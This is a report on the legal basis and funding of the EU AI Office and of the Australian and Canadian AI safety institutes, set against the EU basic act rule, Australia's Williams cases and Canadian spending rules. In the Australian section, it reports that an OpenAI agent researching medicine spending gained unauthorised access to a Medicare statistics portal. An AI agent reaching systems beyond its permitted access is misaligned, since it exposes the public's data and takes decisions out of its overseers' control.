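The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, set up its AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, had reached a political deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, but neither institution had yet adopted the text. The Act did not enter into force until 1 August 2024. For about half a year, the Office could study AI models and prepare for the new law, but it had no power over the companies that made them.

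### The decision of January 2024

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives its legal basis only as "Having regard to the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union", without naming an article. The Commission placed the Office inside its technology department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology. Like the UK's AISI, the Office is part of a larger body and has no legal personality of its own. The decision took effect on 21 February 2024 "as a matter of urgency", so that preparations could begin before the Act was adopted.

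Some of the Office's tasks did not depend on the Act. It could monitor AI markets and technology, help European companies adopt AI and contribute to international talks. It could also prepare for the Act by developing benchmarks for very large models, consulting developers and researchers, helping to draft guidance and encouraging codes of practice.

The decision also gave the Office the tasks of investigating breaches of the rules on general-purpose models and evaluating models under the "forthcoming Regulation". No such rules were in force until that regulation applied. If the Office had asked OpenAI in March 2024 how much compute it had used to train GPT-4, OpenAI could have ignored the request.

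The Commission took a small political risk by creating the Office so early. Member states' ambassadors did not endorse the final text of the Act until 2 February, nine days after the decision to create the Office, and France had been among the doubters. If the Act had failed, the Office could have continued its market monitoring and international work, but it would have had no Act to enforce.

### Conferred powers and internal organisation

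Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union limits the EU to the powers its member states have given it, a rule known as the principle of conferral. The Commission needs authority from the treaties, or from legislation based on them, even to hire scientists.

The Commission has clear authority to organise its own staff. Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union gives it executive and management functions and lets its President decide on its internal organisation. Article 249 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires it to adopt rules of procedure for itself and its departments. The January decision would have been clearer if it had cited these articles. The omission probably did no harm, because moving officials into a new team doesn't change anyone else's rights or duties, and EU courts normally hear challenges only to measures that change them.

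The Commission could not have required developers to submit reports without a proper legal basis. In *France v Commission* (1993), the Court of Justice annulled a Commission "communication" that required governments to send data every year on every state-owned manufacturer with a turnover above 250 million ecus (the forerunner of the euro). A directive already let the Commission ask governments for financial information about such companies when it thought this necessary, but the communication created a new obligation, and the Commission had cited no treaty provision authorising it. A Commission notice in early 2024 requiring annual reports on training compute would very likely have failed for the same reason.

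### Why a separate agency needs legislation

An independent agency would have taken much longer to create. The Parliament and the Council usually set one up by regulation, as they did in 2010 with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps supervise financial markets. The Commission can create an "executive agency" by its own decision, but only under an existing Council regulation and only to run EU spending programmes.

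The Financial Regulation, the EU's rulebook for its budget, also has a category called "European offices", which includes the anti-fraud office OLAF. According to the 2024 version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission must do a cost-benefit study and inform the Parliament and the Council before it sets one up, and must give the office its own budget line with a detailed annex. Despite the AI Office's full name, a footnote in the January decision states that it is not a European office in this sense. This saved time, but MEPs did not get a separate annex of the Office's costs.

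The limits on what an agency may do go back to *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a predecessor of the Commission, charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap and left two bodies formed under Belgian private law to run the scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment that relied on those bodies' work, and the Court annulled the demand. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks if it supervised them strictly, but not wide discretion over economic policy, because people to whom the treaty gave no responsibility would then be making the choices.

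The Court applied the rule more flexibly in the 2014 short-selling case, C-270/12. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. A 2012 regulation let ESMA ban the practice in an emergency, and the UK argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because ESMA could act only if markets or financial stability faced a threat with cross-border effects and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other authorities and review each ban at least every three months, and its decisions could be challenged in court.

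An EU agency with power to halt a dangerous training run could probably pass this test if its founding regulation defined the dangers and what the agency had to prove. A general power to decide how much AI risk Europe should accept would be closer to what the Court rejected in *Meroni*. The Commission avoided the problem by keeping the AI Office in-house. The AI Act treats references to the Office as references to the Commission, which takes the binding decisions.

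### The basic act rule

The Commission can organise its own staff, but Article 58 of the Financial Regulation lets it spend EU budget money on an action only if a basic act already authorises that action. The Parliament and the Council must therefore normally agree twice, once on the law and once on the budget. The UK's new services rule has a similar aim, but the EU rule is binding law, and a court can annul spending that breaks it.

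Article 58 exempts four main kinds of spending, provided the action falls within the EU's powers:

- Pilot projects, which test whether an action is feasible and useful, may run for up to two years.
- Preparatory actions, which lay the ground for proposals for future action, may run for up to three years.
- The Commission may pay for work that follows from its own institutional role or from powers the treaties give it directly.
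- Each institution may pay its own running costs.

Spending ceilings also apply across the whole EU budget, not to each project. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2019) listed them as €40 million a year for pilot projects, €50 million a year for new preparatory actions and €100 million for preparatory actions in total. These figures come from the 2018 version of the regulation, which was still in force when the Commission created the AI Office. A new version replaced it in September 2024. The European Commission's funding page, *Pilot projects and preparatory actions (PPPAs)*, gives a combined maximum of €140 million a year, which matches the earlier figures.

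The Penguin Companion to European Union's *Pilot projects and preparatory actions* notes that under these exceptions the budget decision comes before any legislation, which reverses the usual order. They would suit a two-year trial of a system for collecting compute reports, but not a permanent office.

### The 1998 ruling on poverty grants

The rule became prominent because of a dispute over anti-poverty grants. The Commission had proposed a programme against poverty and social exclusion, but Britain and Germany objected and the Council did not adopt it. The 1995 budget already contained money for the programme. In January 1996 the Commission announced it would use this money to fund individual projects instead.

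The 86 projects cost 9 million ecus (£7 million) in all, according to Helm's report for The Independent, *UK ready to challenge aid for poor of Europe*. Some were to help prisoners and the long-term unemployed return to normal life, and others were for travelling families or former prostitutes looking for work. Officials in Brussels argued that the budget allowed the projects and that they were not part of the blocked programme. The British government objected that they had no legal base. In April 1996, Peter Lilley, the social security secretary, told MPs that the Commission had offered no legal justification and that Britain had gone to the Court of Justice (Hansard, 1996).

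The Court ruled for Britain on 12 May 1998 in Case C-106/96, *United Kingdom v Commission*. It held that any "significant" action needed a basic act as well as a budget entry. The headnote in *United Kingdom v Commission (Judgment)* traces this requirement to the treaty, which set different conditions for passing laws and adopting budgets. If a budget entry were enough, the Commission could fund a programme that the Council had refused to put into law.

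Legislation did not define significant action, and the Court did not fully define it either. The Court held that the Commission had to prove that an action was not significant, because spending without a basic act was the exception. *Proceedings of the Court of Justice in 1998*, a review of the year by the Court's president, Rodríguez Iglesias, explains how the judges applied this. The Commission could not rely on the projects' modest cost or short duration, since a cheap or brief action can still be significant. The degree of EU coordination did not matter either. The judges looked at the projects' activities, aims and beneficiaries and found that they continued an earlier programme at a time when the Council was clearly not going to extend it. They were neither pilot projects nor preparation for future action.

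The Court annulled the Commission's decision but let the projects keep their money, because the Commission had already made almost all the payments. The ruling had a large effect on other programmes. European Voice (1998) reported that the Commission began checking the legality of 900 budget lines. It suspended about 100 of them, according to European Sources Online's *EU budget* (1998). By July it had wholly or partly released 75, and another 16 were waiting for legislation.

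The judgment also disrupted funding for charities. In the House of Lords, Lord Avebury asked why the British government had not arranged protection for grant recipients beforehand. According to Hansard, the government replied that no existing grants had stopped, although the Commission had suspended new ones during its review. On 17 July, ministers, MEPs and the Commission agreed a settlement that included a legal base for 200 million ecus of funding for development charities.

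That settlement also changed the test. Under the European Parliament's *Interinstitutional agreement* (1998), which also contains the forerunners of today's ceilings, every action needs a basic act unless it falls within a listed exception. The Commission must therefore show that a project fits one of the exceptions, and it no longer helps to argue that the project is too small to be significant.

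### Paying for the Office's first year

The Commission planned a staff of about 100 and wanted to finance the Office by reallocating money within the Digital Europe Programme, an existing fund for digital technology. Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that member states had questions about both plans. The January decision specified where the money would come from but did not set a total budget. The table compares this arrangement with the basic act rule.

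| Expense | Source of the money | Likely legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent officials | Existing staff of the same department | Exception for an institution's running costs |
| Contract staff | Digital Europe money for administrative support | The 2021 regulation that created the programme |
| Benchmarks, studies and other projects | Digital Europe money for AI | The same regulation |

Paying the permanent officials raises little legal difficulty, since the Commission would have paid them anyway. The projects also have a fairly secure legal basis, because the Digital Europe regulation has a specific objective on AI and supports testing facilities. The January decision could not have served as the basic act, because the Court had held in 1998 that adopting one was a matter for the legislature, and the Commission cannot authorise its own spending.

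The case for the contract staff is weaker. The programme's support money is for helping the Commission run the programme, and some of these people were preparing to enforce a different law. The budget's wording did not originally cover them either. The Commission requested a change through *Draft Amending Budget No 1 to the 2024 budget*. The draft cites a regulation of 28 February 2024, so the request came at least a week after the Office's formal start. The European Parliament (2024) said the change would let the programme pay the Office's external staff. MEPs accepted it with reservations about using programme money for staffing, according to Parltrack, a site that tracks EU legislation.

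A strict reading of the 1998 ruling would still leave some doubt after that change, because new budget wording cannot widen a basic act. But this was a much milder case than the poverty grants. In 1996 the Commission spent money on something the Council had declined to approve, whereas in 2024 both branches of the legislature had agreed on the AI Act and then approved the budget change. Nobody appears to have challenged this in court, and the Act soon provided a firmer legal basis by giving the Office its own statutory role.

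The Office has since grown larger than originally planned. An MEP asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, replied in 2026 that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*.

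### What the AI Act added

The Parliament and the Council based the Act mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them harmonise national laws for the single market. The Act gave the Commission the power to compel, which the January decision could not give it. The Act applies to companies outside the EU if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A developer in California can avoid the Act by withholding its model from European customers, but not by keeping its offices and servers in America.

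The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's order. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Its developer would have to notify the Commission but would not have had to report the model under Biden's main threshold.

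The Commission's powers over such a model build up in stages:

1. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. This can happen before training starts. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument.
2. The Commission can demand documents and other information it needs to check compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline.
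3. If the answers are not enough, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
4. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. If the developer breaks the rules or refuses any of these requests, intentionally or through negligence, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

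For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. Developers can contest the Commission's fines before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase them.

Developers' duties under the Act started to apply on 2 August 2025, though models put on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties or impose fines until 2 August 2026, so the Office still relied on cooperation for the first year. Most of the leading Western developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but if the code had been the whole scheme, refusing to sign would have exempted it.

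The legislature has since widened the Office's role. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July. It took effect on 27 July and made the first formal amendments to the Act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the Office now also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, and has new powers to investigate. Exceptions cover areas such as law enforcement, border management and the courts. The Commission could not have made these changes by revising its January 2024 decision, because they alter who may supervise companies and how.

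### Who may change the threshold

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new bans and later deadlines for high-risk systems among the main changes, but no new compute threshold. The Commission can change the current threshold of 10^25 without another Act, because Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with technological advances such as better algorithms or more efficient chips.

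To do so, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that can change details of an Act but not its essential elements. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, then sends the adopted text to the Parliament and the Council. Either can block the delegated act within three months and can extend that period by another three. The Commission's power to adopt these acts runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it sooner. Biden's Commerce Secretary could update the American thresholds without giving Congress a similar veto.

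The European threshold of 10^25 operations is under the same pressures that made the American one outdated. A thousand B200 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could reach it in about 129 days, so it no longer covers only the largest companies. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028. A higher threshold would let the Office concentrate its 40 or so safety staff on fewer models, but it would miss more of those trained efficiently.

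The Act reduces this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can consider the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, and the Act's panel of independent scientists can alert it to models that may qualify. If the threshold were raised, the Commission could therefore still designate smaller models, but the Office would have to find them without an automatic notice from the developer. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act itself to make developers obtain a licence before training, because the Commission could not impose that requirement through a delegated act.

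## The Australian and Canadian institutes and their spending limits

Australia and Canada both set up AI safety institutes inside existing departments without passing an Act. Both countries inherited the British idea that ministers can make contracts and spend money much as a private person can. Canada has largely kept it, but Australian judges have limited this power since 2012, in a way comparable to the EU rule that lets a court annul spending without a basic act. Either government can pay its own scientists, but an Australian minister who wants to pay a university to test models faces a constitutional question that a Canadian minister can mostly ignore.

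### An institute inside the industry department

Australia committed to an AI safety institute at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and announced one 18 months later, on 25 November 2025. In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, industry and science minister Ayres (2025) told reporters that the institute would operate from his department, test and monitor models, and advise on gaps in regulation. He left its budget to the government's mid-year budget update a few weeks later.

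The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has since released two of its briefings to ministers under freedom of information law (FOI 300439). *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* dates from the day before the announcement, and the second briefing is a progress report from February 2026. Officials planned the institute as a branch of the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division, with four teams, one each to track emerging risks, test advanced models, advise agencies and regulators, and check whether those bodies had acted on the advice. Some monitoring work had already begun, and officials expected in-house testing of frontier models to start by 30 April 2026.

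The mid-year update gave the department A$29.8 million over four years for the institute, and an ongoing A$7.9 million a year from 2029-30. The four-year funding averages A$7.45 million a year, less than a tenth of the British institute's budget. If each employee cost A$200,000 a year including overheads, that average would pay for about 37 people and leave nothing for computing.

Officials told ministers that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body, has no statutory powers" and would not advise the public directly. Like AISI, it depends on companies' goodwill for early access. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists among its activities memorandums of understanding with frontier laboratories and joint tests with other countries' institutes.

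The briefings cite an Act on public spending for the rules on buying computers, and describe the ordinary procedures for hiring public servants. The released text names no Act or section of the Constitution as authority for creating the institute. Much of the text is blacked out, so this is weak evidence that officials never discussed the point. The department withheld passages under exemptions for Cabinet decisions, officials' internal deliberations, national security and its operations. It did not mark any redaction in the main text of either briefing with the separate exemption for legal advice.

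Officials most likely saw no legal problem in adding a branch to their own department. Questions about spending begin when the institute pays people outside the department.

### Appropriation and the power to spend

Section 61 of the Australian Constitution gives the federal government, known as the Commonwealth, its executive power. The section describes this power only as extending to the "execution and maintenance of this Constitution, and of the laws of the Commonwealth". Under sections 81 and 83, the government's revenue goes into a single fund, and ministers may take money out only under an appropriation made by law.

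For most of the twentieth century, the Commonwealth argued that if Parliament had appropriated money for a purpose, ministers needed no other authority to spend it on that purpose. The High Court, Australia's highest court, rejected this argument in three cases between 2009 and 2014.

In response to the global financial crisis, the Australian government paid a one-off bonus to taxpayers who earned up to A$100,000 a year, which was challenged in *Pape* (2009). The High Court of Australia's summary of the case, *Bryan Reginald Pape v The Commissioner of Taxation* (2009), records that Pape was entitled to A$250 and asked the court to declare his payment unlawful. All seven judges agreed that sections 81 and 83 of the Constitution do not give the government power to spend, so it must find that power elsewhere in the Constitution or in an Act.

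Pape still lost, because the court upheld the Act that created the bonus by four votes to three, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Validity of tax bonus payments upheld*. The majority held that section 61 allows the government to respond to a national economic emergency, and that Parliament can pass laws incidental to that response. The government kept its stimulus package, but it could no longer rely on the legal theory behind much of its other spending.

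In *Williams* (2012), Ronald Williams challenged Commonwealth payments to a Christian organisation, Scripture Union Queensland, for a chaplain at his children's state school in Queensland. The payments were made under a national programme that had no Act behind it apart from the annual appropriations. Williams argued that they breached the Constitution's protection of religious freedom, and lost on that point. But six of the seven judges held that the government had no executive power to sign the funding agreement or make the payments.

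The government had assumed that ministers could spend money on any subject that Parliament could legislate about, without a specific Act. Four of the six judges rejected that assumption. An Australian minister therefore needs an existing Act to make most grants for AI research, even if Parliament has the power to pass one.

### Section 32B and the second chaplains case

Hundreds of other grant programmes rested on the same basis as the chaplaincy programme. Within days, Parliament inserted section 32B into the Act now called the Financial Framework (Supplementary Powers) Act 1997, as the Australian Government Solicitor explains. The section gives the Commonwealth power it would otherwise lack to make a grant or enter an agreement that involves paying public money, provided that regulations list the grant, the agreement or the programme it belongs to.

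Parliament approved more than 400 schemes at once in this way, and ministers can add others by regulation. Either house can disallow an addition, but neither has to debate or approve it first. *Commonwealth Executive Power and Accountability Following Williams (No. 2)*, a paper on the Australian Parliament's website, records heavy criticism of this arrangement. James Spigelman, a former Chief Justice of New South Wales, complained that the government had virtually reproduced its own view of executive power in a statute.

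Williams sued again because the chaplaincy programme was on the list, and he won in the High Court of Australia's *Williams v Commonwealth of Australia* (2014), usually called *Williams (No 2)*. The judges read section 32B as authorising only payments that Parliament has constitutional power to authorise, rather than striking it down as a whole. They then asked whether any such power covered school chaplains.

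The government relied mainly on Parliament's power to provide "benefits to students". The court held that this meant material help with needs a person has because they are a student, such as relief from a cost they would otherwise pay. A chaplain's support for the general wellbeing of everyone at a school was not a benefit of that kind. Scripture Union also relied on Parliament's power over corporations. The judges held that a law letting the government pay a corporation does not regulate anything the corporation does, so it is not a law about corporations.

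The government also asked the court to reconsider its 2012 decision. It argued that ministers could at least spend on anything "reasonably capable of being seen as of national benefit or concern". The judges found it hard to think of any programme Parliament would fund without considering it a benefit to the nation, so the test would not limit spending. The States had been consulted about the chaplains and supported them, but the judges gave this no weight. When the government complained that the 2012 decision had caused considerable inconvenience, they observed that the only inconvenience it had identified was having to pass legislation.

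The government had started from the powers of the British executive and then looked for reasons to reduce them. In the most important passage, the court called this a false starting point. Britain has a single central government and no written constitution, whereas Australia's Constitution divides power between the Commonwealth and the States. British history can help to explain section 61, but an Australian minister cannot assume that she has the same common-law powers as a British one.

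The government declined to recover the money it had paid to Scripture Union. It rescued the programme by using section 96 of the Constitution, which lets Parliament grant money to the States on conditions. From 2015 the Commonwealth paid the States, which paid the chaplains.

### Paying staff and funding a university

Paying the institute's own staff is easier to justify. Section 64 of the Constitution provides for government departments, and the Public Service Act 1999 lets the head of a department hire employees. Parliament has voted money to run the department. The judges in the *Williams* cases did not question the government's power to pay for the ordinary work of its departments. Testing models at the institute is ordinary work, because advising ministers on technology is part of an industry department's normal job. The same reasoning should cover laptops, rent and access to a commercial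 model through its developer's paid service.

Now suppose the institute wants to give a university A$2 million over two years to test whether frontier models help people commit crimes. The university would choose its own researchers and own its results, which makes this grant much closer to the agreement with Scripture Union. Mondaq's *Williams No 2 overview* concludes that a grant programme is most likely invalid unless it falls within one of Parliament's listed powers or the "nationhood" part of section 61, which covers matters peculiar to a national government.

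The minister would need an appropriation wide enough to cover the grant and an Act that authorises it. General rules about managing public money would probably not be enough, because in 2012 six judges refused to treat one such rule as authority for the chaplaincy payments. She could add the programme to the section 32B list or use the Industry Research and Development Act 1986, which lets the minister set up science and research programmes by a legal instrument that either house can disallow.

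Neither Act would help unless the research also fell within a subject on which Parliament can make laws under the Constitution. The Constitution does not list science or AI among those subjects, so whether the research qualifies depends on what the university would test.

| Research | Possible power | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model helps someone attack military networks or build a weapon | Defence | Does not extend to ordinary fraud |
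| Whether online chatbots can be tricked into helping criminals | Postal, telephone "and other like services" | Weaker for a model that runs on a company's own computers |
| Joint tests that Australia has agreed to run with other countries | External affairs | The Seoul Declaration is not a binding treaty |
| How well AI companies manage risk | Corporations | A payment does not regulate a corporation |

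The minister would do best to define the programme narrowly. A programme of "research into criminal misuse of AI services supplied over the internet" has a fairly secure basis in the communications power. Most scientists would call the same work "research into AI safety", but a programme described that way is harder to base on any single power.

She could also try relying on the nationhood power instead of an Act. In 1975 Justice Anthony Mason described this power as covering activities peculiarly suited to a national government that nobody else could carry on for the nation's benefit. He gave the national science agency, CSIRO, as an example. His description helps justify a national laboratory that tests models using classified information. It does much less to justify a university grant, because a State could pay for the same research itself. CSIRO works under its own Act, so the example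 does not show that the government could have done without one.

As a last resort, the Commonwealth could give the A$2 million to a State under section 96 on condition that the State passes it to the university. This is legally safe, but the State would have to agree, and the work would take longer.

A defective grant might well go unchallenged. Williams could sue because the chaplain worked at his children's school, and the High Court of Australia accepted his right to bring the second case only in its particular circumstances, including support from the States. Few people have a comparable interest in a grant for testing software. The most likely challengers would be a State government or a rival university, and each would have to weigh suing against its own chances of getting federal money.

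### The Medicare breach and the turn to legislation

By the time the Australian government announced the institute, it had decided against new compulsory rules for AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk systems and relied on existing privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported a divided response. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the plan to regulating drones with road rules. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan's approach of looking for gaps in existing law, because AI has so many uses.

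The following May, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, was still defending that choice. He said the government had not put AI under a single regulator because AI would be part of the whole economy, according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course and promised to legislate national standards for AI companies and data centres. Charlton still described safety as a job for every relevant regulator, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026).

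By then an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website, although ministers did not know it. In June the agent was researching public spending on medicine when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it discovered this in August and that its review found no evidence the agent had reached patient records. The company told the government in September. The incident was one of at least four breaches of Australian government websites, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

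The delay showed the limits of a voluntary system more clearly than the breach, whose direct effects Albanese called minor. The institute had been operating for months, but no law required OpenAI to tell it anything. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify the government. Both said they would welcome a law requiring them to do so.

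The Australian Federal Police said in early November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. A prosecution would have been difficult in any case, because the main federal offence of unauthorised access requires proof that the accused meant to obtain the data and knew that they had no permission. An AI agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know what the agent was doing.

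On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. One was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company could be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew, but courts would have to decide what steps are reasonable when even the developer cannot fully predict a model's behaviour.

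Albanese also promised an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breached safety obligations, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly. The government expected to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the legislation in 2027. The announced duties cover incidents and testing, not the size of training runs, so they would not be a compute-reporting scheme.

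The institute's role in the new system is still unclear. Information Age reported that the institute would carry out the independent assessments from inside the industry department, but Reuters reported that the regulator would do so. If the regulator bases penalties on the institute's tests, companies could become less candid with the institute. AISI also depends on such candour.

A parliamentary committee tried to address this problem in October by urging the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to make early access for security agencies a condition of training models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies had to disclose, although regulators could still investigate independently,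 according to Piper Alderman. The committee also wanted evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees. Laboratories that train their models abroad might meet the requirement through other countries' institutes. That would be practical for Australia, but those institutes would need access themselves, and even the British one temporarily lost it in September.

The new regulator should be easier to justify under the Australian Constitution than a research grant. Parliament can make laws about foreign corporations, and about trading and financial corporations formed in Australia. Since 2006 the High Court has read this power broadly enough to cover most rules about what such companies do. Ordering OpenAI to report a breach would regulate a foreign corporation's conduct. Paying a university to study the breach would not regulate anyone, so it would be harder to justify under this power.

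Australia's Parliament has already imposed one new duty that covers some AI products. The Digital Duty of Care Act, passed on 25 November 2026, requires online services, including AI chatbots, to protect Australians from seriously harmful material and conduct. The government had proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. It lacked a Senate majority, so it agreed to raise the maximum to 5% of a company's global revenue in return for the Greens' votes, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia passes online safety law*. The American ambassador objected that vague definitions of harm would lead platforms to censor lawful speech. The opposition leader has promised to repeal the Act if he wins the 2028 election, though he would need the votes of both houses.

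### Canada's institute and its failed bill

Canada tried to pass a law first. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced Bill C-27, which combined privacy reforms with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, a term it left ministers to define in regulations. The minister could have demanded records, ordered audits and stopped the use of a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm. The maximum fine would have been the higher of C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for breaching the main duties, and the higher of C$25 million or 5% for the worst offences.

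The bill passed second reading in April 2023 and stayed in committee. Critics objected that it left too much to regulations, and that the proposed AI and Data Commissioner would be an official in the department that promoted the AI industry. The government offered extensive amendments that autumn, partly to cover general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. It also published a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, intended for use until the bill passed.

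In April 2024 the Canadian government announced a C$2.4 billion package for AI, including C$50 million over five years for a safety institute and C$5.1 million for the commissioner's office, which did not yet exist in law. François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024, while Bill C-27, which provided for the commissioner, was still in committee. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General ended the parliamentary session at his request. All government bills that had not passed lapsed, including C-27.

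The commissioner would have had no powers without the bill, so that plan ended when the bill failed. The Canadian institute continued because it needed only staff, money and partners. It is part of the industry department. Some of its research goes through the National Research Council, a federal body with its own Act, and some through CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation that funds university scientists.

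Mark Carney's government, which took office in March 2025, did not revive the bill that year. Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May, said he would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and would not bring back the old bill in full. Government spending on AI still grew, and the November 2025 budget proposed about C$926 million over five years for public AI computing.

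### Contracts and grants in Canada

Canadian courts have stayed closer to the British view of what ministers may do. In *Verreault*, a case from the 1970s, a Quebec minister signed a contract with a builder for a home for the elderly. A new government cancelled it and argued that the minister lacked statutory authority to sign. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the ordinary rules about who can make a contract also apply to the Crown, and that the contract was valid because no statute restricted the minister's power to make it. An Australian court applying *Williams* to a similar federal contract would instead ask what gave the minister the power to make it.

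The federal government also claims a broad "spending power". The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg argued that the government may give money to any person or institution for any purpose, and may attach conditions that it could not impose by law. The Supreme Court came close to this position in 1991. The federal government had limited the growth of its payments towards welfare programmes in the three richest provinces, and Manitoba argued that this regulated a provincial matter. The court replied that withholding federal money from a provincial matter does not regulate it.

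If the Canadian institute wanted to give C$2 million to the University of Toronto to test models, the minister would need an appropriation and would have to follow the government's rules on grants. The Department of Industry Act makes the minister responsible for science and technology in general terms. The minister would not have to show that the research concerned defence or communications. The federal spending power can be disputed, because the Constitution does not mention it and Quebec governments have long objected to federal spending on provincial matters such as education.

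Under the Financial Administration Act, no payment may leave the federal treasury without Parliament's authority, and every government contract still contains an implied term that payment depends on an appropriation for that year.

### The Speakers' rulings on Estimates

Canadian MPs developed their own safeguard against governments that try to make law through the budget. Governments sometimes put a one-dollar item in the annual Estimates so that its wording could widen a programme or change an existing Act. MPs would approve it along with hundreds of other items after very little debate.

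In March 1977 James Jerome, the Speaker of Canada's House of Commons, ruled that ministers should not use an item in the Estimates to obtain authority that belongs in a bill. He reasoned that the government gets its authority to act from legislation and the money to do so from an appropriation. Speaker Jeanne Sauvé applied the same principle in 1981. The rulings resemble Britain's 1932 Concordat, but a Speaker can enforce them by removing an item before MPs vote, whereas the Concordat relies on the Treasury to restrain itself.

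Under these rulings, a Canadian minister could ask for C$10 million to run the AI Safety Institute, since the department already has a broad responsibility for technology, but not for even one dollar "to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations". Any MP could object to that item, and the Speaker would almost certainly rule it out of order. The C$5.1 million for the AI and Data Commissioner would have been less clear. Ministers could have spent some of it on planning, but Parliament could not have given the commissioner the power to order an audit just by voting the money.

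The safeguard is a rule of parliamentary procedure, so courts do not enforce it. If nobody objected and Parliament passed the item, judges would treat it as part of a valid Act. The rule also only stops governments from legislating through spending items. It does not stop a minister from using existing powers to start an expensive new programme, which the *Williams* decisions prevent in Australia.

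### Why the two federations differ

Part of the difference comes from the two constitutions. Australia's constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament may make laws and leaves most of the rest to the States. Under section 96, the Commonwealth can fund those other subjects by granting money to States that agree to its conditions. If it could pay schools and universities directly for any purpose, it would seldom need the States' agreement. Canada's constitution lists powers for both levels of government and gives the remainder to the federal Parliament. A new subject such as AI is therefore easier to present as a federal matter in Canada, although education and local business remain provincial.

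Requiring a separate Act would add more scrutiny in Australia than in Canada because their upper houses differ. The Australian Senate is elected and often outside the government's control, but under section 53 of the Constitution it may not amend bills that fund the ordinary annual services of government. A minister who could create a programme through an appropriation alone would therefore avoid the kind of bargaining that raised the penalties in the Digital Duty of Care Act. Several judges in the 2012 case were concerned about the Senate's role for this reason. Canada's Senate is appointed and rarely obstructs government spending.

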